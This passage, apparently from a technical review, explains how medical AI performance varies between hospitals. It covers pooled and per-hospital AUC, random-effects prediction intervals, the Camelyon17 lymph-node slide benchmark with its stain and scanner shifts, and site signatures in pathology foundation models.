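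For this reason, *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) computes a separate AUC for each group of patients and then combines the results. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) describes another summary, the average of the hospitals' AUCs weighted by each hospital's share of the diseased patients. This removes comparisons between patients at different hospitals, so the model that uses only the hospital scores 0.5, as it should. But the problem of weights remains. The improved model would score 0.89, because 97% of the diseased patients are at A.

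Comparing patients from different hospitals is sometimes relevant. If a model sorts X-rays from several hospitals into one queue for a radiologist, a sick patient from one hospital should come before a healthy patient from another. Michael and Tian show in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve* that either kind of AUC can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.5. They argue that the better measure depends on what causes the differences between groups. Scores may differ between two hospitals because one has sicker patients or because the hospitals use different scanners.

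### A pool that looks worse than its hospitals

Differences between hospitals can also lower the pooled AUC. Suppose two hospitals have the same size and prevalence. At the first, healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 and diseased patients' scores follow one centered on 1.8, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the AUC is 0.90. The second hospital has identical patients, but its scanner adds 2 to every score. Its AUC is still 0.90.

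Healthy patients at the second hospital now have an average score of 2, higher than the average for diseased patients at the first. A diseased patient from the first hospital outscores a healthy one from the second only 44% of the time. A diseased patient from the second hospital almost always outscores a healthy one from the first. These two kinds of pair and the two within-hospital kinds are equally common, so the pooled AUC is the average of 0.90, 0.90, 0.44 and 1.00, or 0.81.

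A larger shift in scores between hospitals could lower the pooled AUC to 0.70. With 20 hospitals whose scores lay far apart, it could fall to 0.52, even though the model would still rank patients well at each hospital. Hospital A had higher scores than Hospital B, but it also had many more cases, so the difference in scores raised the pooled AUC instead of lowering it.

*Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC lower than three of the four hospitals' separate AUCs. The researchers tried to identify which of 328 dialysis patients at four Chinese hospitals used medicines differently from their prescriptions. They held out each hospital in turn and fitted the model to the other three. The AUCs at the held-out hospitals were 0.63, 0.79, 0.46 and 0.77, and the pooled AUC was 0.60.

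The predicted risks also fitted some hospitals much worse than others, as expected if shifts between hospitals lowered the pooled AUC. Part of the shift may come from the method, since each hospital's scores came from a separately fitted model. Only 72 patients in the whole study used their medicines as prescribed, so the four AUCs are imprecise. Still, the pooled AUC of 0.60 is a poor guide to performance at the two hospitals with AUCs near 0.8 and at the one where the model did no better than guessing.

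### One threshold for several hospitals

A shift in scores does more practical harm when hospitals share a threshold. Suppose developers want to detect at least 85% of cases at a large hospital and a small one. The model separates sick from healthy patients equally well at both, with an AUC of 0.96, but the small hospital's equipment lowers every score by one standard deviation. The developers choose a threshold that meets the target on the pooled data:

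| | Large hospital | Small hospital | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 368 | 66 | 434 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 66% | 87% |
| Healthy patients | 3,600 | 900 | 4,500 |
| False alerts | 571 | 20 | 591 |
| Specificity | 84% | 98% | 87% |

The pooled sensitivity of 87% meets the target, but the model misses a third of the cases at the small hospital. That hospital has a fifth of the diseased patients but just over half of the missed cases. Its staff may not notice the problem, because about three in four of their alerts are correct, compared with two in five at the large hospital. They see the alerts every day, but they learn about a missed case only if someone later makes the diagnosis and checks what the model did.

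Lowering the small hospital's threshold by one standard deviation gives it the same sensitivity and specificity as the large hospital. Developers of sepsis alerts have sometimes set a separate threshold for each hospital. But a new threshold fully fixes the problem only if all patients' scores have shifted by the same amount. Suppose the small hospital's healthy patients score the same as those at the large one, and its sensitivity is 66% because its sick patients have milder disease. Lowering the threshold until the model catches 92% of the sick patients would also flag half of the healthy ones. The hospital would have to choose between missed cases and false alerts, and the pooled figures would not help it decide.

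### Chance differences at small hospitals

A low figure at a small hospital may be due to chance, so readers need to see the number of cases beside it. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% at each of 20 hospitals, and each hospital tests it on ten diseased patients. There is a 92% chance that at least one hospital will measure a sensitivity of 60% or lower. With 100 diseased patients at each, this would almost never happen. Some published results are based on even fewer cases. In *Diagnostic prediction of ulcerative colitis using simplified endoscopic features*, one of the four hospitals had only 54 usable patients, seven of whom had the disease, and the study rightly advises caution about that hospital's AUC. The breast cancer study that computed separate AUCs required at least 30 pairs per group, but one patient who responded to treatment and 30 who did not are enough to make 30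 pairs. Leaving small hospitals out of the results would hide any failure there. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for comparing a clinical model's performance between groups of patients, flags groups that are too small to test and warns that an imprecise result is not evidence of equal performance.

### Measuring the spread between hospitals

With dozens of hospitals, a reader needs a summary that separates real differences from chance. A random-effects summary treats the hospitals in a study as a sample from a larger population of hospitals, each with its own true AUC. These true values have a mean μ and a standard deviation τ. The AUC measured at hospital k also contains a sampling error with variance σ_k², which is larger when the hospital has fewer patients. To estimate μ, researchers weight each hospital by

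1 / (σ_k² + τ²).

If the hospitals differ little, τ is small and the large hospitals dominate the pooled score because their results are more precise. As the differences grow, τ² comes to make up most of every denominator and the weights become nearly equal, since a precise result from one hospital is then weak evidence about the others.

The summary comes with two intervals. The confidence interval shows how uncertain the mean is, and its width depends on the standard error SE of the estimated mean. The prediction interval, which applies to a new hospital, also includes the spread τ. For 95% coverage it is approximately

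μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where t is close to 2 if the study includes many hospitals. Adding hospitals reduces SE, so the confidence interval keeps getting narrower. But it doesn't reduce τ, because the hospitals really do differ, and the prediction interval can never become much narrower than μ ± 2τ.

van Klaveren and colleagues applied this method to a model for predicting death within six months of a head injury. The model uses a patient's age, movement responses and pupil reactions. They fitted it to 2,081 patients at 35 European hospitals and measured its c-index, a version of the AUC that also takes account of when patients died. Over all the patients together, the c-index was 0.80.

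The average of the hospitals' separate results depended heavily on the weights. It was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with weights based only on the precision of each result. One hospital had 494 of the patients and another had 107 of the 553 deaths, so weighting by patients or by deaths gave a single hospital a large influence.

The random-effects mean was 0.77, and the standard deviation between hospitals, τ, was about 0.085 (τ² = 0.0072). With 35 hospitals, t is 2.03, so differences between hospitals alone add about 0.17 on either side of the mean. The full prediction interval ran from 0.60 to 0.95, so at a new hospital the model might rank patients almost perfectly or only a little better than guessing. The researchers estimated that about three-quarters of the variation in the measured values was not due to chance.

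They then tested the same model on 1,421 patients at 21 Asian hospitals. The mean c-index was slightly lower than in Europe, at 0.75, but the prediction interval was much narrower, from 0.67 to 0.83. A hospital that needs a c-index of at least 0.65 might reasonably prefer the Asian results despite the lower mean, because a c-index below 0.65 is less likely there.

When a study includes hundreds of sites, the prediction interval can be much wider than the confidence interval. Riley and colleagues analysed results for QRISK2, a British formula for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, from 364 general practices. The average AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide. Earlier studies of QRISK2 had reported only combined results, so readers could not see this variation.

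De Jong and colleagues tested eight models, including the COVID-19 model that predicted far too many deaths at some sites and too few at others. Another looked nearly perfect on average, with 96 deaths for every 100 it predicted. The confidence interval for that average was 59 to 155 deaths per 100 predicted, and the prediction interval for a new site was 21 to 428.

These intervals are approximate. The usual formula assumes that the hospitals' true results follow a bell curve, and when van Klaveren and colleagues repeated their European analysis on a different mathematical scale, the prediction interval changed to 0.58 to 0.89. The method also assumes that the new hospital resembles those in the study. If all the studied hospitals used the same make of scanner, the interval would not apply to a hospital with another make.

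A hospital can sometimes better estimate how well a model will perform there by using results from similar hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the other centres, where 10% did. Every model did better at the specialist centres, so a general hospital that relied on the combined results would somewhat overestimate the models' performance.

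## Camelyon17: tumour detection at five Dutch hospitals

Camelyon17 is a public collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. Because the slides come from five Dutch hospitals, researchers have used them for years to compare ways of making a model work at a new hospital. Some networks trained on them were right about 93% of the time at three of the hospitals but only 70% of the time at another.

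### The slides and the patches

Camelyon17 has 1,000 slides, collected for a competition to build programs that measure how far a patient's cancer has spread through the lymph nodes. The training and test sets both included slides from all five centres, so the competition did not measure performance at a new hospital. *Uncertainty-guided annotation enhances segmentation with the human-in-the-loop* (2024) names the centres as the university hospitals of Radboud and Utrecht, Rijnstate Hospital, Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital and Laboratorium Pathologie Oost-Nederland. The last is a pathology laboratory, though most studies count it as a hospital.

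Pathologists outlined the tumours on only 50 slides, ten from each centre. For the WILDS version, Koh and colleagues cut these slides into 455,954 patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each about a tenth of a millimetre across. A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel in its central 32 by 32 square lies inside a pathologist's outline. That central square has room for only a few cells. The researchers kept nearly all the tumour patches and drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of each.

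The centres are numbered 0 to 4 in the public data. The training patches come from centres 0, 3 and 4. Centre 1, the "fourth hospital", is used to choose between versions of a model, and centre 2, the "fifth hospital", is used for the final test. Koh and colleagues chose centre 2 for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive.

Published descriptions of the scanners differ. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, report that centres 0, 3 and 4 shared a scanner and the other two each used a different one. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists 3DHistech scanners at centres 0, 1 and 3, and Philips and Hamamatsu scanners at centres 2 and 4. In both accounts, the fifth hospital used a scanner that none of the training hospitals had, so its images differ from theirs in scanner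 as well as in staining and patients.

### Ten runs of the same network

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network ten times on the same patches, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training patches.

| Test patches from | Slides | Patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
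| Fourth hospital | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

If the runs follow a bell curve, two runs of the same program on the same data would differ by about seven points on average at the fifth hospital. Some runs did well at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them from the runs' results at the other four. They therefore ask anyone submitting a result to their public ranking to train ten networks, rather than the three required for most of their other data sets.

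The 93.2% was measured on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so it is not a true internal test. Neighbouring patches also overlap by two-thirds of their width, so a network may have seen much of the tissue in a test patch during training. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, used different patients for training and testing. An ordinary network, a ResNet18, correctly classified about 91% of the patches from new patients at the training hospitals, but only 24% of those patches contained tumour. It recognised 66% of the tumour patches and 99% of the normal ones, so its accuracy on a balanced set would have been about 82%. At the fourth and fifth hospitals, where the patches were balanced, it scored 59% and 68%. The loss between hospitals is still large, but part of the gap between 93% and 70% may come from testing on new patients.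 The internal test had only three patients, so the 82% is a rough figure.

A network that scores higher at the training hospitals will not necessarily score higher elsewhere. The single network in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* scored 96.6% on other patches from the training hospitals but 67% at the fifth hospital.

Koh and colleagues also tried three general-purpose training methods that use the hospital labels. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the average and spread of the network's internal features. IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier at each hospital, and Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the largest error. All three scored between 85.5% and 86.2% at the fourth hospital, slightly higher than ordinary training. At the fifth, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and Group DRO 68.4%, against 70.3% for ordinary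 training. A developer who compared the methods only at the fourth hospital would have preferred CORAL or IRM, which tied for the highest score there but had the two lowest scores at the fifth.

### Moving one slide into the training set

Much of the loss at the fifth hospital came from unfamiliar slides rather than harder tumours. As a control, Koh and colleagues added one randomly chosen slide from that hospital to the training set, and mean accuracy on its other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slide supplied about 5,000 patches, against roughly 300,000 from the training hospitals, so even a small sample of the hospital's colours and tissue evidently helped a good deal.

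The control result is also uncertain, because accuracy with the extra slide had a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs and the researchers tried only one slide, which may have been unusually helpful or unhelpful. They expect that more slides from the fifth hospital would have raised accuracy further, so a network familiar with that hospital's slides could probably exceed 82.9%.

### Equal internal accuracy, unequal external accuracy

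Camelyon17 is the exception to accuracy on the line. Networks with 95% internal accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. Miller and colleagues measured how closely external accuracy tracked internal accuracy with R², the share of the variation in external accuracy that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.40 for Camelyon17 and 0.98 for their satellite images.

They then tested several possible explanations:

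| Change to the experiment | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Average ten runs of each network | 0.39 |
| Stop training early, judged at the fourth hospital, and average | 0.46 |
| Stop training early, judged at the training hospitals, and average | 0.77 |
| Start from networks pretrained on photographs | 0.05 |
| Start from pretrained networks and average | 0.14 |
| Randomly change the colours of the training images | 0.77 |
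| Randomly change the colours and average | 0.95 |

Averaging removes much of the chance variation between runs, but on its own it did not reduce the scatter, so differences between types of network must account for much of it. Random colour changes made the relation much tighter, and averaging then removed most of the remaining scatter. Plausibly, some types of network rely on colour more than others, and once colour is no longer useful, most of the remaining scatter is due to chance. However, the colour changes also gave every network fairly high internal accuracy, and Miller and colleagues caution that the close relation may not hold for weaker networks. They have no firm explanation for the effect of stopping early.

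The similarity of the test patches may also contribute to the scatter, since the fifth hospital's 85,054 patches come from only ten slides. Miller and colleagues imitated this by making distorted copies of a few photographs of cats and aeroplanes until they had 10,000 test images. The correlation between internal and external accuracy strengthened from R² = 0.66 with very few originals to R² = 0.94 with hundreds. Building the training set from copies mattered much less, and R² was still 0.89 with two originals per class. This suggests that a shortage of test slides causes some of the scatter on Camelyon17, but confirming it would require outlining tumours on more slides.

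### Colour as a shortcut

Balancing tumour and normal patches at each hospital stops a network from using the hospital to guess the label, but colour can still predict the label within a hospital. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) plots the colours of tumour and normal patches separately for each of the three training hospitals. The average colours differed enough that a simple colour threshold could help a network tell tumour from normal patches.

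Tumour cells and the cells of a healthy lymph node take up the two dyes in different proportions, so some of this difference is real. Some may also come from how the patches were balanced, because tumour and normal patches are equal in number within each hospital but not within each slide. Koyun (2026) notes in *PRISM* that if the data were divided by slide, the share of patches containing tumour would range from 0.1% to 83% across the parts. If the slide with the largest tumour spent longer in the dye, darkness would be correlated with tumour across that hospital's patches.

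Suppose that on a darkness scale, a hospital's tumour patches average 60 and its normal patches 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. A network that labels every patch above 50 as tumour classifies about 84% of patches correctly. At a new hospital with paler staining, every patch is 20 points lower. The tumour patches now average 40, so the network detects only about 16% of them. It still classifies almost all the normal patches correctly, and its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each is about 58%.

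The ResNet18 that Siddique and colleagues trained failed in a similar way. It found 25% of the tumour patches at the fourth hospital and 45% at the fifth, but correctly classified more than 90% of the normal patches at both. Other causes could produce the same pattern, since any change that makes tumours look less like the training examples will cause missed tumours.

### Cancer stage also differs

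A network that ignored everything that varies between hospitals would lose useful information. Gao and colleagues note that most patients at two of the training hospitals had stage pN1 cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had the more advanced stage pN2. The stage depends on the size and number of the tumours in the lymph nodes, and it correlates with other tissue features that help identify cancer. If a training method forces the features from all three hospitals to look alike, it may remove signs of advanced cancer as well as stain colour. This could be one reason CORAL did badly at the fifth hospital, although no experiment has isolated this cause.

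Gao and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of the problem, in which a linear model learns from D hospitals with unlimited data from each. Let p be the number of features that vary between hospitals, including both useful features, such as signs of stage, and useless ones, such as stain colour. If D is smaller than p, the model's expected error at a new hospital exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

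C · (1 − D/p),

where C is the excess error of a model that ignores all p features. With three hospitals and 500 such features, the bound is 99.4% of C. More patients from the same three hospitals do not lower it, because a few hospitals offer too few combinations of stain and stage to show which of the two matters.

If the useless features are randomised during training, the model has to learn only about the useful ones. The bound on its excess error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D as the number of hospitals, D, grows. However, the proof requires at least 29 hospitals even if only one feature is useful, so it does not cover Camelyon17, where the evidence that the approach works comes from experiments.

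### Correcting the colour

Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a reference image. A standard version, Macenko normalisation, relies on the fact that the light absorbed by two dyes adds up. If a pixel lets through a fraction I of the light in one colour channel, its absorption is −log I. Across the red, green and blue channels together,

absorption = h · v_H + e · v_E,

where h and e are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin, and v_H and v_E each consist of three numbers that describe a dye's colour. The program estimates v_H and v_E from the image, works out h and e for every pixel, and rebuilds the image using the dye colours of the reference. It has to do this correctly for every new image, and a patch with little of one dye may give a poor estimate of that dye's colour.

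Stain augmentation changes the training images rather than the new hospital's images. The version that Gao and colleagues used also separates the dyes, but with fixed dye colours. It replaces each dye amount S with αS + β, where α is a random number near 1 and β is a random number near 0, and then rebuilds the image. With α = 1.1 and β = −0.05, for example, an amount of 0.80 becomes 0.83. The label stays the same. Training on tumours in many shades should make the network less likely to rely on a particular one.

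Gao and colleagues call this a targeted augmentation because it changes the stain colour but keeps the shapes of the cells. It raised accuracy at the fifth hospital to 90.5%. The best of the other methods they tried, which included general image distortions and training methods like CORAL, reached 75.3%. Some of the general distortions lowered accuracy, perhaps because they blend two images, which mixes up the shapes of the cells.

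The augmentation changes only colour, so a gain of this size means that the networks' reliance on colour caused much of the original loss. The result does not show how much of the colour difference came from the laboratory's dyes and how much from the scanner, because both affect the colours in the image.

### Training on the shapes of nuclei

Tomar and colleagues tried to make the network rely on the shape and arrangement of cell nuclei, which vary less between hospitals than colour does. Their method has four steps:

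1. A separate network, trained to find nuclei, turns each training image into a mask in which the nuclei are white and everything else is black.
2. The tumour network classifies both the image and its mask, and training penalises its errors on both.
3. A further penalty grows with the squared distance between the network's internal features for the image and those for the mask. To keep this small, the network has to describe a coloured image much as it describes a picture of bare nuclei.
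4. Half of the time, the program blacks out everything except the nuclei in the training image, which makes the two easier to match.

At a new hospital, the network needs only the ordinary image.

Tomar and colleagues trained on one centre at a time and tested on the other four. They trained ten networks for each combination of centre and method. The column headings in the table are the training centres, and each figure is the accuracy over the other four centres combined. "Colour changes" means random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, plus some blurring.

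| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 65.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 62.4% |
| Macenko normalisation | 79.3% | 62.4% | 73.3% | 65.8% | 85.9% | 73.3% |
| Nuclear masks | 90.4% | 92.5% | 90.1% | 82.1% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Colour changes | 93.1% | 78.9% | 89.3% | 74.8% | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Macenko and colour changes | 86.3% | 78.7% | 86.2% | 70.0% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
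| Masks and colour changes | 91.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.7% | 91.8% |

Normalisation helped greatly when the training images came from centre 4 but lowered accuracy slightly when they came from centre 1. Random colour changes are simpler than normalisation and did better on average. Combining the two lowered average accuracy by three points compared with colour changes alone. The masks made the biggest difference at centres 1 and 3, where colour changes alone had worked worst. With both masks and colour changes, accuracy hardly depended on the training centre.

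Further tests support the idea that the method works because the networks rely on nuclei. When Tomar and colleagues filled each nucleus with a uniform nucleus-like colour, which removed its inner texture, accuracy hardly changed. When they erased the nuclei and filled the gaps with surrounding tissue, the networks found almost no tumours. The method also needed the penalty on the distance between features, because accuracy averaged only 87.8% with masks and colour changes alone.

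The improvement did not carry over fully to other tissue. On 151 slides of tumours in the breast itself, the networks trained with masks and colour changes averaged 78.8%, compared with 71.7% for colour changes alone. The researchers suggest that pathologists may have outlined those tumours differently. They also point out that epithelial cells, which line organs and ducts, are almost certainly cancerous in a lymph node but may be healthy in the breast. A network that learns to treat these cells as cancer can therefore work on lymph nodes from all five Dutch centres but fail on breast tissue.

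### Holding out each hospital

The usual WILDS test does not measure how a model would do if another hospital were left out. Tomar and colleagues found that, with colour changes, accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 93.1% depending on which centre the model was trained on. Centre 2 looks distinctive, but training there did not give especially poor results. Each accuracy figure pools four test hospitals, so it could hide a failure at one of them.

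Other studies that vary the hospitals have different drawbacks. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) trained on four hospitals instead of three but again tested only on the most distinctive one. *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) tested on whole slides and held out each hospital once. It used a different random seed for each hospital, so the spread of its results reflects differences between training runs as well as between hospitals.

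Koyun has the most complete design, with models trained on each hospital and tested on each of the others separately, which gives 20 pairs. The models use features from eight pretrained networks. Koyun focused mainly on calibration and found that more labelled patches from the training hospital generally improved it at the other hospitals. On pairs of data sets that also differed in tissue and in the definition of the disease, more labels often made calibration worse. Extra data from one hospital therefore seem to help another only if the model already separates the classes reasonably well there.

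### Results at the fourth and fifth hospitals

The accuracies below are for models trained on centres 0, 3 and 4 and tested at the two remaining hospitals. Gao and colleagues focus on the fifth hospital.

| Model | Year | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, mean of ten runs (Koh and colleagues) | 2021 | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Network with stain augmentation (Gao and colleagues) | 2023 | – | 90.5% |
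| Pretrained CLIP (Gao and colleagues) | 2023 | – | 96.0% |
| Pretrained CLIP with stain augmentation (Gao and colleagues) | 2023 | – | 97.1% |
| DenseNet-121, one run (*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*) | 2026 | 78.7% | 67.3% |
| ResNet18 (Siddique and colleagues) | 2026 | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Small vision transformer (Siddique and colleagues) | 2026 | 76.1% | 67.3% |
| Evidence Field (Siddique and colleagues) | 2026 | 84.5% | 86.8% |

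CLIP, a large network that OpenAI pretrained on captioned web images, scored highest at the fifth hospital after Gao and colleagues trained it further on the Camelyon17 patches. It reached 96.0% even without stain augmentation, so the drop to 70% applies to networks trained only on these 30 slides. Pretraining does not always help this much, as the varied results of Miller and colleagues' pretrained networks show. Pathology foundation models, which are trained on tissue images instead of web images, also have difficulty with differences between hospitals.

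Evidence Field is the best of the recent models trained only on Camelyon17. It has 10,550 parameters, compared with 11 million in the ResNet18. Like Macenko normalisation, it starts from the absorption of light, and it measures each pixel partly against the average of its patch. If a hospital's images are darker by the same fraction at every pixel, absorption rises by the same amount everywhere, and subtracting the patch's average removes the change.

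Siddique and colleagues work for the company that developed Evidence Field, and their comparison somewhat favours Evidence Field. They tried four versions of their own model but only one of each competitor, and they trained the competitors without colour changes. An ordinary network trained with such changes (stain augmentation) would be a fairer competitor. Gao and colleagues trained one that did better at the fifth hospital, though they used a different set of training patches.

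The ResNet18 also did worse at the fourth hospital than at the fifth, while both DenseNet results show the opposite. Which of the two hospitals is harder therefore depends on the network or on chance.

### Ten slides per hospital

Chance plays a large part because patches from the same slide resemble one another. If N patches come from slides with m patches each, and the results for two patches from the same slide have a correlation of ρ, the patches are worth only about

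N / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. The fifth hospital has 85,054 patches, or about 8,500 per slide. If ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about 100 independent patches. The standard error of an accuracy of 70% would then be 4.6 percentage points, when a calculation that treated every patch as independent would give less than 0.2.

Siddique and colleagues measured this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole patients. The dataset has eight patients from the fourth hospital and nine from the fifth. At the fourth hospital, the ResNet18's AUC was 0.74 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.87) and Evidence Field's was 0.94 (0.83 to 0.98). A difference of two or three points between methods on Camelyon17 may therefore depend on which patients were included, even if it appears consistently over ten training runs. The large gains from colour changes are more convincing, partly because they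 appeared with every training centre.

The fifth hospital is also a poor guide to the average drop in performance at a new hospital, because Koh and colleagues chose it for how unusual its slides looked. With only two held-out hospitals, nobody can estimate how much results vary between hospitals well enough to predict the result at a sixth.

Some labels are also doubtful. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* (2024) found missing tumour outlines, blurred boundaries and poor staining in Camelyon17 and its predecessor, Camelyon16. If a pathologist overlooked a small tumour, a network's correct detection of it will count as an error.

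Accuracy on balanced patches is a poor guide to how accurately a model would diagnose patients. At the fourth hospital, Evidence Field found 76.7% of the tumour patches and was right about 92.2% of the normal ones. With equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, 91% of its alerts are correct, but if tumour made up 1% of the tissue, only 9% would be. A healthy lymph node with 10,000 patches would have about 780 false alerts, so a pathologist could not treat a single flagged patch as a sign of cancer. But a model that misses three-quarters of the patches in a large tumour will still flag hundreds of them and may well identify the patient correctly. A drop in sensitivity poses the greatest risk to patients whose tumours cover only a few patches, and an average over all patches gives these patients very little weight.

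## Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

The networks that fell from 93% to 70% on Camelyon17 were trained on only 30 slides. Pathology foundation models are trained on thousands or millions of slides, which vary far more in staining and scanning. The models' features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. This does little harm in some models, but in others the features depend more on the hospital than on whether the tissue is tumour or normal.

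### Recognising the hospital in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Many foundation models learn partly from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slides from many hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify the site that had submitted each slide. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network given only clinical characteristics, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623. The first network must therefore have relied mostly on the appearance of the slides rather than on differences between the patients.

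After stain normalisation, the average AUC for identifying the site still exceeded 0.85 with every method the researchers tried. Normalisation made some of the average colours more alike but had little effect on texture, the pattern of light and dark in neighbouring pixels.

Howard and colleagues then trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours, such as mutations and survival. They first divided the patients into training and test sets at random, and then again with all of a site's patients in the same set. The AUC was on average 0.069 lower when each site's patients were kept together, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics that they could predict with the random split.

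A shortcut could explain this fall in accuracy, because patients' outcomes differed between sites. In the breast cancer data, only two sites had a majority of patients who got worse within three years. A network that recognises slides from those two sites can predict a poor outcome without finding any sign of it in the tumour. But networks also lose accuracy on unfamiliar slides when they use no shortcut, which may explain some of the fall.

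### The robustness index

A foundation model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and developers then train a simple classifier on those features. During pretraining, the model tends to learn whatever patterns recur in the images. A laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as a type of cell, so the features tend to represent both.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 TCGA patches, which covered five cancer types and five sources. (This is a different de Jong from the author of the COVID-19 study.) A simple classifier named the source of 93% to 99% of the patches, depending on the model, but the cancer type of only 69% to 83%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because some patches contain too little tissue to show which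 organ they came from, while every patch shows the stain.

To compare the two influences directly, the researchers looked at which patches lie close together in feature space. For each patch i, they found the k nearest other patches and counted how many had the same class y and how many came from the same hospital c. Their robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

R_k = Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_j = y_i) / Σ_i Σ_j 1(c_j = c_i).

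Here j runs over the k neighbours of patch i, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A value above 1 means that patches of the same class cluster more strongly than patches from the same hospital.

The later version ignores neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, or neither, because they don't show which of the two matters more. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS the number with another class from the same hospital. Added up over all patches,

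RI = SO / (SO + OS).

This version always lies between 0 and 1. The two can disagree, as with this invented tumour patch from Hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours in two models:

| Neighbours | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, Hospital A | 5 | 9 |
| Tumour, Hospital B (SO) | 1 | 0 |
| Normal, Hospital A (OS) | 3 | 1 |
| Normal, Hospital B | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio version | 6/8 = 0.75 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
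| Bounded version | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0/1 = 0 |

Model 2 has the better ratio because nine of its neighbours each add one to both counts, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The bounded version gives Model 2 the worst possible score, but that score is based on a single neighbour.

For the same patches and the same k, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a bounded index of 0.5, since both mean that SO equals OS. Scores from different data sets are harder to compare. If a model's features contained no information, the bounded index would be 0.5 for four classes and four hospitals, but 0.29 for six classes and three hospitals. Scores also depend on k. De Jong and colleagues used 50, while *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25.

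### Ten models, then twenty

Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, and it reached just 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon 0.84. Phikon's successor, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, so newer models are not always more robust.

de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. They used two cancer types with patches from all five sources, so a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The classifier was in effect matching hospitals. Logistic regression, which can learn to ignore unhelpful features, tended to misclassify the same patches. That suggests the hospital misled it too, though some of those patches may simply be hard for any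 method.

In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the work to 20 models. Their public test collection, PathoROB, has about 100,000 patches from 34 hospitals and uses the bounded index. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 in the first version of the study, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

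A summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learnt to associate with healthy tissue. Models trained on both images and text were among the most robust. Aignostics, a company that took part in the study, uses PathoROB to promote its own foundation model, so results from other groups are especially useful.

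In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 pathology models and DINOv2-B, a network trained only on ordinary photographs. They used PathoROB's lymph node patches, which come from two of the Dutch hospitals. The table shows how accurately a patch's nearest neighbours predict its hospital and whether it contains tumour.

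| Model | Pretraining images | Accuracy for hospital | Accuracy for tumour | Bounded index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | About 177,000 slides | 93% | 98% | 0.84 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 96% | 99% | 0.81 |
| DINOv2-B | Photographs | 91% | 92% | 0.56 |
| UNI2-h | More than 350,000 slides | 99% | 99% | 0.52 |
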